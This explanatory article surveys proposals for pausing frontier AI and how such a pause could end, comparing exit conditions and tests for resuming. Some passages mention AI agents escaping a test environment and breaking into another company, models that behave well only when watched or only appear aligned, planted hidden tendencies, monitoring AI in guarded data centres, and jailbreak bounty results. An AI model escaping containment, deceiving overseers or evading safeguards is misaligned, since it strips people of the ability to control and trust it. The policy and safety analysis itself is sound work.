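# How an AI Pause Should End: Exit Conditions and the Risk of an Unplanned End

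## What is an AI pause, and how can one end?

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to specified kinds of AI development, usually the training of systems more capable than those already in use. A few companies could agree on one, a state could impose it, or several states could write it into a treaty. Most people who propose a pause want time to learn how to control more capable systems, to write rules for them, or to let the public decide whether it wants them. A pause could end when the parties meet conditions they set in advance, or it could expire on a set date. It could also collapse because a party left, cheated or lost interest, even though the original danger remained. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the end of a pause has had little study because early proposals concentrated on the restrictions.

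### The technology in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given moment. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, with Chinese developers some months behind. The core of each system is a model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. During training, specialised chips process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model does well at its tasks. Inference means running the finished model. A halt to training does not stop inference, so every existing model stays in service.

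Both activities use compute, which the economist Gan (2026) defines in *Agreements Have a Clock* as the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI company runs. The same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or support safety research, so a company that stops training can still use them. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Capability also grows through algorithmic progress, which means better methods that get more capability from the same compute. As Finke points out, a cap on training compute therefore slows AI development without stopping it, because developers still find better data and algorithms.

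Many proposals target superintelligence in particular. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of building such a system with present methods. Their main worry is alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intended. Developers cannot simply type in a goal, because training produces the weights and nobody can read them well. They can test a model, but they cannot be sure how it will behave in untested situations. People who doubt all this may still want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment, criminal misuse or the risk of war between racing states.

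### What a pause covers, and whom it binds

"Pacing" became a popular term in mid-2026 and usually means a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), insists that it does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Gan uses the word for anything below full speed, including a complete pause, so the boundary between pacing and pausing is loose. A permanent ban differs from both because nobody intends to resume. Confusion over these terms has already undermined a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog review of the debate, the policy researcher David Manheim concluded that many opponents had been attacking something the supporters were not proposing.

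Pauses differ in what they stop. The narrowest would stop only the largest training runs, while Scher and colleagues propose a much broader pause. Their plan would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make cheating easier to hide. People could keep using existing AI.

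Under a freeze on deployment, a model exists but customers cannot use it. In summer 2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The number of parties to a pause matters at least as much as its scope. A company acting alone can pause immediately. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But a company can also easily take back a promise to pause. Anthropic pledged in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, then loosened the pledge in 2026 so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to the Los Angeles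 Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*.

A state that pauses alone gains limited time, though the figures for how much are estimates or assumptions, not measurements. Scher and colleagues estimate that a purely American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Gan models a generic leader and follower rather than particular countries, and assumes that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch up. The reasoning is that a follower learns a good deal from the leader's advances, and has less and less left to copy once the leader stops. Gan took the 12-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it.

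### How the question of ending arose

The public argument started on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

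The letter set a minimum length for the pause and listed work to be done, but it did not connect the two or specify what should happen if six months passed and the protocols did not exist. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, said that the governance measures on the list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

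Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the request was far too small. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium, with a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years as algorithms improved. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more.

By the time of the debate that Manheim wrote about, the organisers could find nobody to defend a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. According to Astral Codex Ten, when to lift a pause had become one of the main disagreements. Among the debaters, Matthew Barnett feared that a pause would continue long after it had served its purpose, as some supposedly temporary moratoria had. Nora Belrose predicted that the decision to lift it would become a culture war issue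 with almost no connection to the state of safety research.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. It sets no end date and does not specify who would declare that scientists agree. About 65,000 people signed within weeks, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included Nobel laureates, former members of Congress from both parties and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

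AI companies began discussing a pause in 2026. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. The British peer Lord Hunt cited this remark in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to argue that governments would have to act first. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point, but that its model Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase.

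Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause. They said that Anthropic would expect to use it if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

Anthropic did not answer any of the three questions in its essay. A commentary on the National University of Singapore's website objected that Anthropic had described the button but left out the exit criteria, without which "a pause is merely a deferral". That is a fair description of the essay, though Anthropic had presented these as open questions and promised to hold talks on them in the following months.

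On 28 July 2026, the week after the incident at OpenAI became public, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprinted the full text a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, when the letter had 1,224 signatures and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet or say how a slowdown would end.

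The signatories agreed on little beyond that request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. An OpenAI employee who signed promised to fight any pause that lasted forever, and warned of "endless unachievable gates to proceed". Conditions that nobody can satisfy would make a pause permanent in practice.

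People still disagree about whether to pause at all. At a conference panel in November 2026, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

### Fixed term, exit conditions, or no stated end

The 2023 and 2025 proposals correspond to three designs. A fixed-term pause ends on a set date unless the parties renew it. The most detailed example is Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario from which Gan starts. In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

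An exit condition is a requirement, set in advance, that relaxes or ends a pause once it is met. Finke separates conditions that relax an agreement from those that terminate it. Under a compute cap, for example, the parties might raise the limit tenfold after each successful check until it no longer restrains anyone, a procedure known as staged relaxation. Any check can produce a false pass, which is a decision that the exit conditions are met when resuming is still unsafe.

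An indefinite pause has no end date and no agreed conditions for ending. Some of its advocates want certain systems never to exist, while others decline to guess when those systems would be safe. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how treaties work, the parties to any treaty, even an indefinite one, can end it at any time if they all consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, one state generally cannot withdraw on its own unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

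When the parties to a pause fix the conditions for ending it, they leave the end date open. Suppose that a treaty forbids larger training runs until researchers have demonstrated a specified safety method. The pause would relax after two years if they had succeeded by then, but it would still be in force after twenty if they had not. Under a fixed term, by contrast, training may resume on the day the term ends, whether or not anyone has learned anything.

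A pause can also combine these designs. Finke recommends a five-year pause during which a new organisation drafts the exit conditions. If the parties cannot agree on them by then, they may extend the pause by two years or let it end.

### The possible endings

A pause can end in at least seven ways.

| Ending | What happens | Planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions met | The parties, or a body they appointed, find that the exit conditions hold and lift the limits, at once or in steps | Yes |
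| Date reached | The fixed term runs out and nobody renews it | Yes |
| Agreement to stop | All parties consent to end the pause | Depends on whether it has served its purpose |
| Withdrawal | One party leaves openly, with its purpose unmet | No |
| Breakout | One party resumes secretly or suddenly while the others still comply | No |
| Overtaking | An outsider passes the developers who stopped | No |
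| Loss of support | Voters or leaders turn against the pause, and governments repeal it or stop enforcing it | No |

The last column uses Finke's test of whether the agreement had achieved its purpose when it ended. The one exception is a fixed term that expires before the safety work is done, which counts as planned because everyone knew when it would end, even though the danger may be no smaller than before.

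An unplanned end can be lawful, since a state that gives notice under a withdrawal clause is complying with the treaty. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. He has in mind a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. Members would need to be free to respond before that state finished building a data centre.

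Breakout comes with no such notice. As Anthropic observes, a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, and whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. The others' protection is the response window, the time they have to respond before a breakout becomes decisive.

The ways a pause can end also overlap. Belrose argued in 2023 that progress in countries outside a pause sets a deadline for those inside it, because political pressure to lift the restrictions quickly grows as the outsiders catch up, making a gradual exit hard to arrange. A government under that pressure might give formal notice of withdrawal, cheat, or persuade its partners to end the pause by agreement.

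A hasty end to a pause would matter because of compute overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause and that developers could use all at once when it ends. Halting training does not by itself stop chip production. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Barnett expected an indefinite pause either to collapse and release the accumulated compute, or to survive only through increasingly harsh international pressure.

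## What conditions for lifting a pause have been proposed?

People who propose a pause have named four kinds of condition for lifting it. Technical conditions concern whether anyone knows how to build more capable AI safely. Institutional conditions require certain inspectors, controls and organisations to exist first. Social conditions cover public consent and whether society can cope with effects such as mass unemployment. Strategic conditions depend on what rival states do, and some would end the pause even if development had become no safer. Most proposals include a technical condition, but its strictness varies considerably, and hardly any proposals specify what would count as meeting it.

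### Passing a harder test

In *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed an early scheme in which AI companies would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or developing biological weapons. If a model failed the tests, its developer would stop training and deploying it, and the other developers would stop work on similar models.

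The rule for ending the pause is that "developers only resume their paused activities if certain safety thresholds are reached." Before then the developer would have to isolate the model, find out why it failed, try to make it safer and restrict how customers could use it. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the bar for resuming might be higher than the bar for pausing, so that a model would face harder and more varied tests than the ones it had failed. That seems sensible, since a developer could otherwise adjust the model until it barely passed the original tests.

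They defined neither bar. They expected each case to need a discretionary judgement about technical, social and organisational factors. Their scheme also covers only one dangerous model and others like it. Most later proposals would halt frontier development as a whole, so there would be no failed test for a model to retake.

### Consensus, consent and proof

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, as quoted by Scher and colleagues, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would stay in place until most scientists agree that its development "will be done safely and controllably". The public would also have to give its "strong" support. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still objected, the prohibition would remain.

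The words "will be done" would require scientists to agree on how developers will actually behave, since a company could know a safe method and skip it to save time. When Hunt restated the conditions in his call for a British-led moratorium, he wrote that there must be consensus that "it can be done safely", which would require agreement only that a safe method exists. He probably intended no difference, but anyone drafting a treaty would have to choose between the two wordings. They would also have to decide which public's support is needed and how much support counts as "strong".

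PauseAI, an activist movement that campaigns for a global treaty, has worded its condition in several ways. Its October 2024 proposal calls for a halt to training AI systems stronger than GPT-4 until people know how to make them safe and "keep them under democratic control" (PauseAI, 2024). Later, the same proposal allows training such systems only if their safety "can be guaranteed".

Another PauseAI page, *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, exists in two versions. In the one that appears to be older, on an undated test copy of the website, PauseAI wanted a "good enough consensus" that people know how to develop aligned AI however powerful it is, with systems in place to do so "carefully and democratically". On the live page, it wants a "broad consensus" that people know how to develop frontier AI safely, both technically and democratically.

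If that order is right, the condition became stricter in one respect, because a broad consensus is harder to reach than a good enough one. It became looser in another, because researchers would need to know only how to build the frontier systems of the day. Under the older wording, they would have had to solve alignment for AI of any power before anyone trained a modest successor to today's models.

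In both versions, the campaigners also write that development should resume when "provably safe AI" becomes possible. Proof is a much higher standard than consensus. Most engineers would agree that modern airliners are safe, but nobody has proved it. Nobody can read a model's weights well, so a literal proof of safety would probably require a different kind of AI from what companies build now.

PauseAI's campaigners accept that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case the condition would never be met and they would never allow anyone to train such systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a pause could become a taboo and permanently deprive humanity of AI's benefits. The campaigners say that stating the conditions clearly addresses this worry, though it helps only if somebody can meet them. They would relax the pause slightly by approving individual training runs whose safety they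 could assure, so that researchers could still learn from larger systems.

### A research record and a monitored project

The fullest list comes from Scher and colleagues. They say that the details remain open to debate, but that the conditions for lifting restrictions may include these:

- a strong field of alignment research, with "a years-long track record" of solving the problems it takes on
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
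- strong controls on misuse and proliferation, meaning the spread of dangerous AI into more hands
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds "with due caution"

World leaders might also want progress on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability before they lift anything.

Because the condition requires a years-long record, the restrictions would stay in place for years even if a researcher solved alignment tomorrow, while the field showed that its solutions held up. Scher and colleagues argue that experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt, potentially decades, and can shorten it later if they decide that less time is enough. They concede that a pause of about five years might cut the risk substantially, but it might not be enough. They think leaders would want at least some years to work on the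 other problems even if alignment turned out to be easy.

It is less clear where the record would come from. The proposed cap on training would leave researchers only existing models and small new ones to study. Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, so a spotless record on weaker models might provide little evidence about superintelligence.

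Their fourth condition also means that ending the pause would not bring back today's industry, in which companies race each other. PauseAI's campaigners are warier of a central project because it would create a single point of failure. They would let governments decide whether to have one once a pause is in place.

### What Plan A's restart depends on

Plan A puts the pause later, when AI is much more capable, so that AI systems can do most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues recommended it in *AI 2040* (July 2026), which is written as a year-by-year story. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. An article in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, outlines the timetable, and other accounts describe what ends each stage.

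| Period | What developers may do | What ends the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Run existing models, but train no new ones | Governments agree on a system of inspection and open research |
| 2030–2035 | Train stronger models under a shared ceiling | AI reaches the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2039 | Use expert-level AI, but build nothing more capable | Researchers can reliably train honest, altruistic AI and verify that it is safe |
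| From 2040 | Advance towards superintelligence | No further pause is planned |

The two halts end under different conditions. The 2029 halt ends when institutions are ready. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, training resumes after long negotiations, once frontier companies are required to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Alignment doesn't have to be solved by then. The United States and China then raise the ceiling together, a form of staged relaxation. The 2035 halt ends when a technical condition is met.

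Although Plan A's scenario gives dates, its pause could last beyond 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, report that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself, explains that the restart comes so soon "just for narrative flow". He would wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised that certainty would take that long.

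He describes two conditions. Once people are "very certain that AIs are fully aligned", they would give the AI systems the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making ordinary policy. Building superintelligence would come later and require meeting a higher standard, an alignment plan that will provably work for superintelligence. He puts the handover first because he thinks the main dangers of waiting, such as war or a collapse of the deal, come from people, and nobody would need to hurry if aligned AI were guarding against those dangers.

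This makes the first decision extremely important. If the expert-level systems only appeared to be aligned, they would already hold the weapons. People would also be asking them whether superintelligence was safe, and could wrongly approve it based on their answers.

One proposed plan for avoiding this is to keep AI systems in guarded data centres they could not escape, with other AI systems watching them, until people can trust them. The systems would still do useful research during this time, starting with work to make them trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. People would assign them the main problem only after that, with tens of billions of researcher-years of effort. In the best case, this work would replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that allows proofs.

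Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. With a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed, he thinks a few years could plausibly be enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more pessimistic. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes his objection that people working on alignment with AI "are likely to converge on wrong answers". Soares suspects that the honest answer would be to back off from superintelligence built with anything like modern methods, and that people would push on regardless. He favours Plan S, a full shutdown, which the AI Futures Project describes as an alternative to Plan A. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the version of Plan S that the group likes best, in which developers stop first and resume once the world has had "several years to think about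 things" and has planned a safe way forward. Kokotajlo and his co-authors prefer Plan A because they doubt that a shutdown would hold for long.

The two groups also seem willing to accept different risks at the restart. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A, but defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Both numbers are rough and they measure slightly different outcomes, but a restart that satisfied Kokotajlo might well not satisfy Scher and colleagues.

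### Exits that have nothing to do with safety

The AI Futures Project also wants an immediate pause, but proposes different conditions for ending it. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) set out the group's position in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks succeed, Plan A or Plan S would replace the pause. If they fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless, American developers should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while the US government looks for ways to slow China down.

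Neither outcome depends on progress in alignment. American leaders would be judging China's intentions, and they could reach a conclusion while AI was still as dangerous as when the pause began. Lifland would not regard such a restart as safe. His group's main goal is still to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and he doesn't think that is only a year or two away. But he considers it worse to stay paused while China builds superintelligence.

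Scher and colleagues foresee something similar under their own agreement, though they don't recommend it. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to weigh the risk that it would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A gentler version of this reasoning is to compare the risk from AI with the risk of waiting. The Astral Codex Ten post points out that AI might save humanity from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters. As a pause goes on, the risk from AI falls while the accumulated risk from everything else rises, and at some point further delay does more harm than good. The author guesses that this point is decades away. On this view, it could be right to resume before anyone is certain about alignment, because waiting would have become more dangerous than resuming. PauseAI's campaigners could not accept this,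 because they would never resume without a solution to alignment.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Technical | Institutional | Social | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | Models reach safety thresholds | Safety controls on the models | Weighed case by case | None |
| 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus | None | Strong public buy-in | None |
| PauseAI | Consensus on safety, or proof of it | Democratic control | None | None |
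| Scher and colleagues | Years-long record, consensus on methods | Misuse and proliferation controls, monitored project | Optional: unemployment, concentration of power | Optional: geopolitical instability |
| Plan A, pause of 2035 | Alignment confirmed | Inspection and open research, already in force | None | None |
| Plan S | None stated | A plan for a safe way forward | None | None |
| Immediate pause for talks (Lifland) | None | None | None | A deal, or China's refusal of one |

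Nobody firmly requires all four kinds of condition. Scher and colleagues come closest, and their proposal would cover all four if leaders adopted its optional conditions. Requiring all four would protect against more dangers, but it would also give a government that opposed the restart more grounds for blocking it. For example, a pause could continue after alignment was completely solved because unemployment was still high.

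A proposal may take an issue seriously even where the table has a blank. Plan A, for instance, treats unemployment as a major concern and proposes a generous public dividend to deal with it, but does not make the restart depend on unemployment.

Proposals state conditions for lifting a pause much more often than they name tests for whether those conditions have been met. Alaga and Schuett name a type of test, the capability evaluation, but do not set a pass mark. The signatories of the 2025 statement and PauseAI's campaigners name no test. One of the most recent calls, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also names no test and does not specify how much improvement would be enough. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security are "in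 a much better place".

### Hahn's criticism of Anthropic

Anthropic's June 2026 essay is the clearest example of a proposed pause with no stated exit. Jungpil Hahn, a professor of information systems at the National University of Singapore, criticized this omission the same month in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, asking, "a pause toward what, exactly?" He asked what alignment research must achieve before development can resume, how well researchers must understand what happens inside a model, what system of governance must exist by then, and who would verify it. Without answers, he argued, nobody could say what the pause was achieving.

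Anthropic leaves these questions open, and the 2025 statement also doesn't specify how well anyone must understand a model's inner workings. Officials and analysts already rely on AI to do research and weigh evidence, and Hahn fears that this habit may weaken the judgement they would need to govern it. More time might make that problem worse. None of the main proposals makes the competence of the people in charge a condition for resuming development.

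Anthropic does not seem to have answered Hahn directly. The nearest thing to a reply is the second part of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026, in which he rejects the premise. Lifland quotes him as calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but doesn't say what would then let it start again. The June essay was more favourable to a pause, saying that Anthropic would expect to join a verified one.

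Amodei proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A government agency could extend the wait substantially, but otherwise it would end on schedule, whatever the company had learned about the model by then. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Lifland's group welcomes the idea but estimates that even a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

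## What evidence could show that it is safe to resume?

Before officials can apply a condition such as "broad scientific consensus", the parties to a pause have to choose something to measure and agree on the result that counts as a pass. Researchers have suggested several tests, including expert judgement, mathematical proof and paid attempts to break a model's safeguards. These tests can provide evidence about existing models, but before anyone built a more capable model, the parties would also need to know how it would behave.

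### Four standards for an exit condition

Finke judges exit conditions by four standards. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have fallen, even when companies do as little as they can to satisfy it. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition holds, using evidence all parties trust. Preservation of sovereignty means a state keeps a realistic way out if it changes its mind about AI. Precedent means earlier treaties have used the condition successfully.

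He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He then grades seven kinds of condition:

| Condition for ending the pause | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
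| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

The grades are his own judgements, and they aren't entirely consistent. For a treaty with no stated condition, he rates precedent as low in the text but medium in the table.

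No condition is both highly accurate and easy to verify. Anyone can check whether a date has arrived, but its arrival is not evidence about the danger. Preparedness, by which Finke means safety research plus society's ability to cope with AI, is much more relevant to the danger but much harder to observe. For example, he suggests that a treaty might require every state to submit a contingency plan for advanced AI. An official could easily confirm that all the plans had arrived without knowing whether any of them would work. A panel that studied the plans closely would learn more, but its members would probably disagree.

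Most of the candidate tests are attempts to measure preparedness. Finke doesn't recommend any particular one, and he considers none of them sufficient alone.

### Asking experts

The parties could appoint a council of AI safety experts and ask it for a number, such as the chance that unrestricted development would cause human extinction within 25 years. They would end the pause once keeping it no longer reduced that chance much. (Finke's wording has the comparison the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

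Governments might well reject the council's answer. They could be more or less cautious than its members, or worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI. It would also be hard to judge how well the council forecasts, because nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past cases.

Experts are also far from agreement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. Finke thinks a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, though he expects their views to converge as the risks become more apparent.

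He also suggests giving the council a narrower job. The parties would list specific research problems, as the Millennium Prize Problems do for mathematics, and the experts would judge only whether someone had solved them. This would be easier to verify, but the parties would have to know which problems to list. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would lift a halt only when people have "justified confidence" that development won't cause a catastrophe. They write that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that confidence, and that many of the safety problems are probably still unknown. A list written today would leave out the unknown problems.

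### Paying people to break the safeguards

Companies already pay outsiders to attack their models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of filters that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filters are separate AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous.

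Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question. Testers had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. According to the company's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six in full detail.

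Anthropic then gave the public a week to test an updated system that refused fewer harmless requests. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions on chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. They had an advantage over real criminals, because an automated grader immediately showed them whether an answer was detailed enough.

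The two systems were not identical, but a government that had relied on the first trial would have trusted a type of safeguard that strangers broke within a week. Something similar happened to a later version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that paid testers found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate system, but experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

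Finke suggests requiring models above some level of capability to pass a test like this without producing any harmful output. Passing would be good evidence about misuse by people, but very little evidence about what a model might do on its own initiative.

### Looking inside the model

A model may behave well because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it detects that it is being observed. Interpretability researchers try to tell these apart by studying what happens inside the model. Much of their work is identifying "features", the distinct concepts a model uses in its computations. If they could list every feature, and the list explained everything the model did, they would have a good basis for predicting its behaviour in untested situations.

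Finke's version of the condition would require researchers to be able to explain a capable model's outputs with a complete set of understandable features. He acknowledges that this has no agreed, precise definition. Completeness is the hardest part, because a set of features that explained 99% of a model's computation could still omit whatever made it dangerous.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that would be easier to score. Someone would train a hundred models to behave identically in a set of situations, but give an unknown number of them a hidden tendency to ignore instructions when nobody is paying attention. Developers would have to identify the models with this tendency using only their tools for examining a model's internals. Passing would be impressive, though planted deception may look different from deception that arises by accident.

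In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no interpretability finding that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues still described the deeper workings of AI models as effectively opaque.

### Proving it

A mathematical proof would cover every possible input, including ones no tester had thought of. Finke's main example is a 2023 plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Researchers would extract from a model's weights the algorithm it had learned, then prove that the algorithm meets written safety requirements. The proof might rule out harmful output or cap its probability.

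Wasil and colleagues explain that proving a model safe requires finding a statement that would be evidence of safety if it were true, and then proving that statement. AI has made proofs much easier to write. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But a proof needs a precise statement, such as Fermat's claim about whole numbers, and "this model will not harm anyone" isn't precise. Existing guarantees mostly concern much simpler properties, such as that a small change to an input won't change the output.

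Wasil and colleagues found few formal safety guarantees for frontier systems in 2024, and Finke wrote in 2026 that many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach. Finke would require a safety proof to cover a class of AI systems that could deliver a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI, so that the proof would be worth having.

### Counting incidents

Most proposed pauses would leave existing AI in use, so governments could count how often it causes harm. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. He thinks a lack of incidents would be weak evidence for relaxing a pause, partly because someone who wanted the pause to continue could deliberately cause an incident.

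His high grade for verifiability seems generous, since the count depends on what people choose to include. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models, and a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry about it, the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). Another organisation might not count a company's risk report.

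Failures can also go unnoticed. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the same document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. A lack of reported failures during those months would have been weak evidence of safety.

Even a complete and accurate count would cover only systems already in use. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had eroded in ways its designers did not expect. Feynman warned that the lack of a catastrophe so far did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the problem.

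### Safety cases and numerical caps

Someone has to combine all this evidence into a decision. In other dangerous industries, engineers do this by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

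If a pause could end only with a safety case, the burden of proof would fall on whoever wanted to resume. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a ban on AI development above a compute threshold unless developers provide affirmative evidence of safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies the same idea to a single central project, which would have to stop at each of several preset thresholds until its technical teams had made a safety case to the board. The project would stay stopped even if the only obstacle was that nobody yet understood the technology well enough to make that case.

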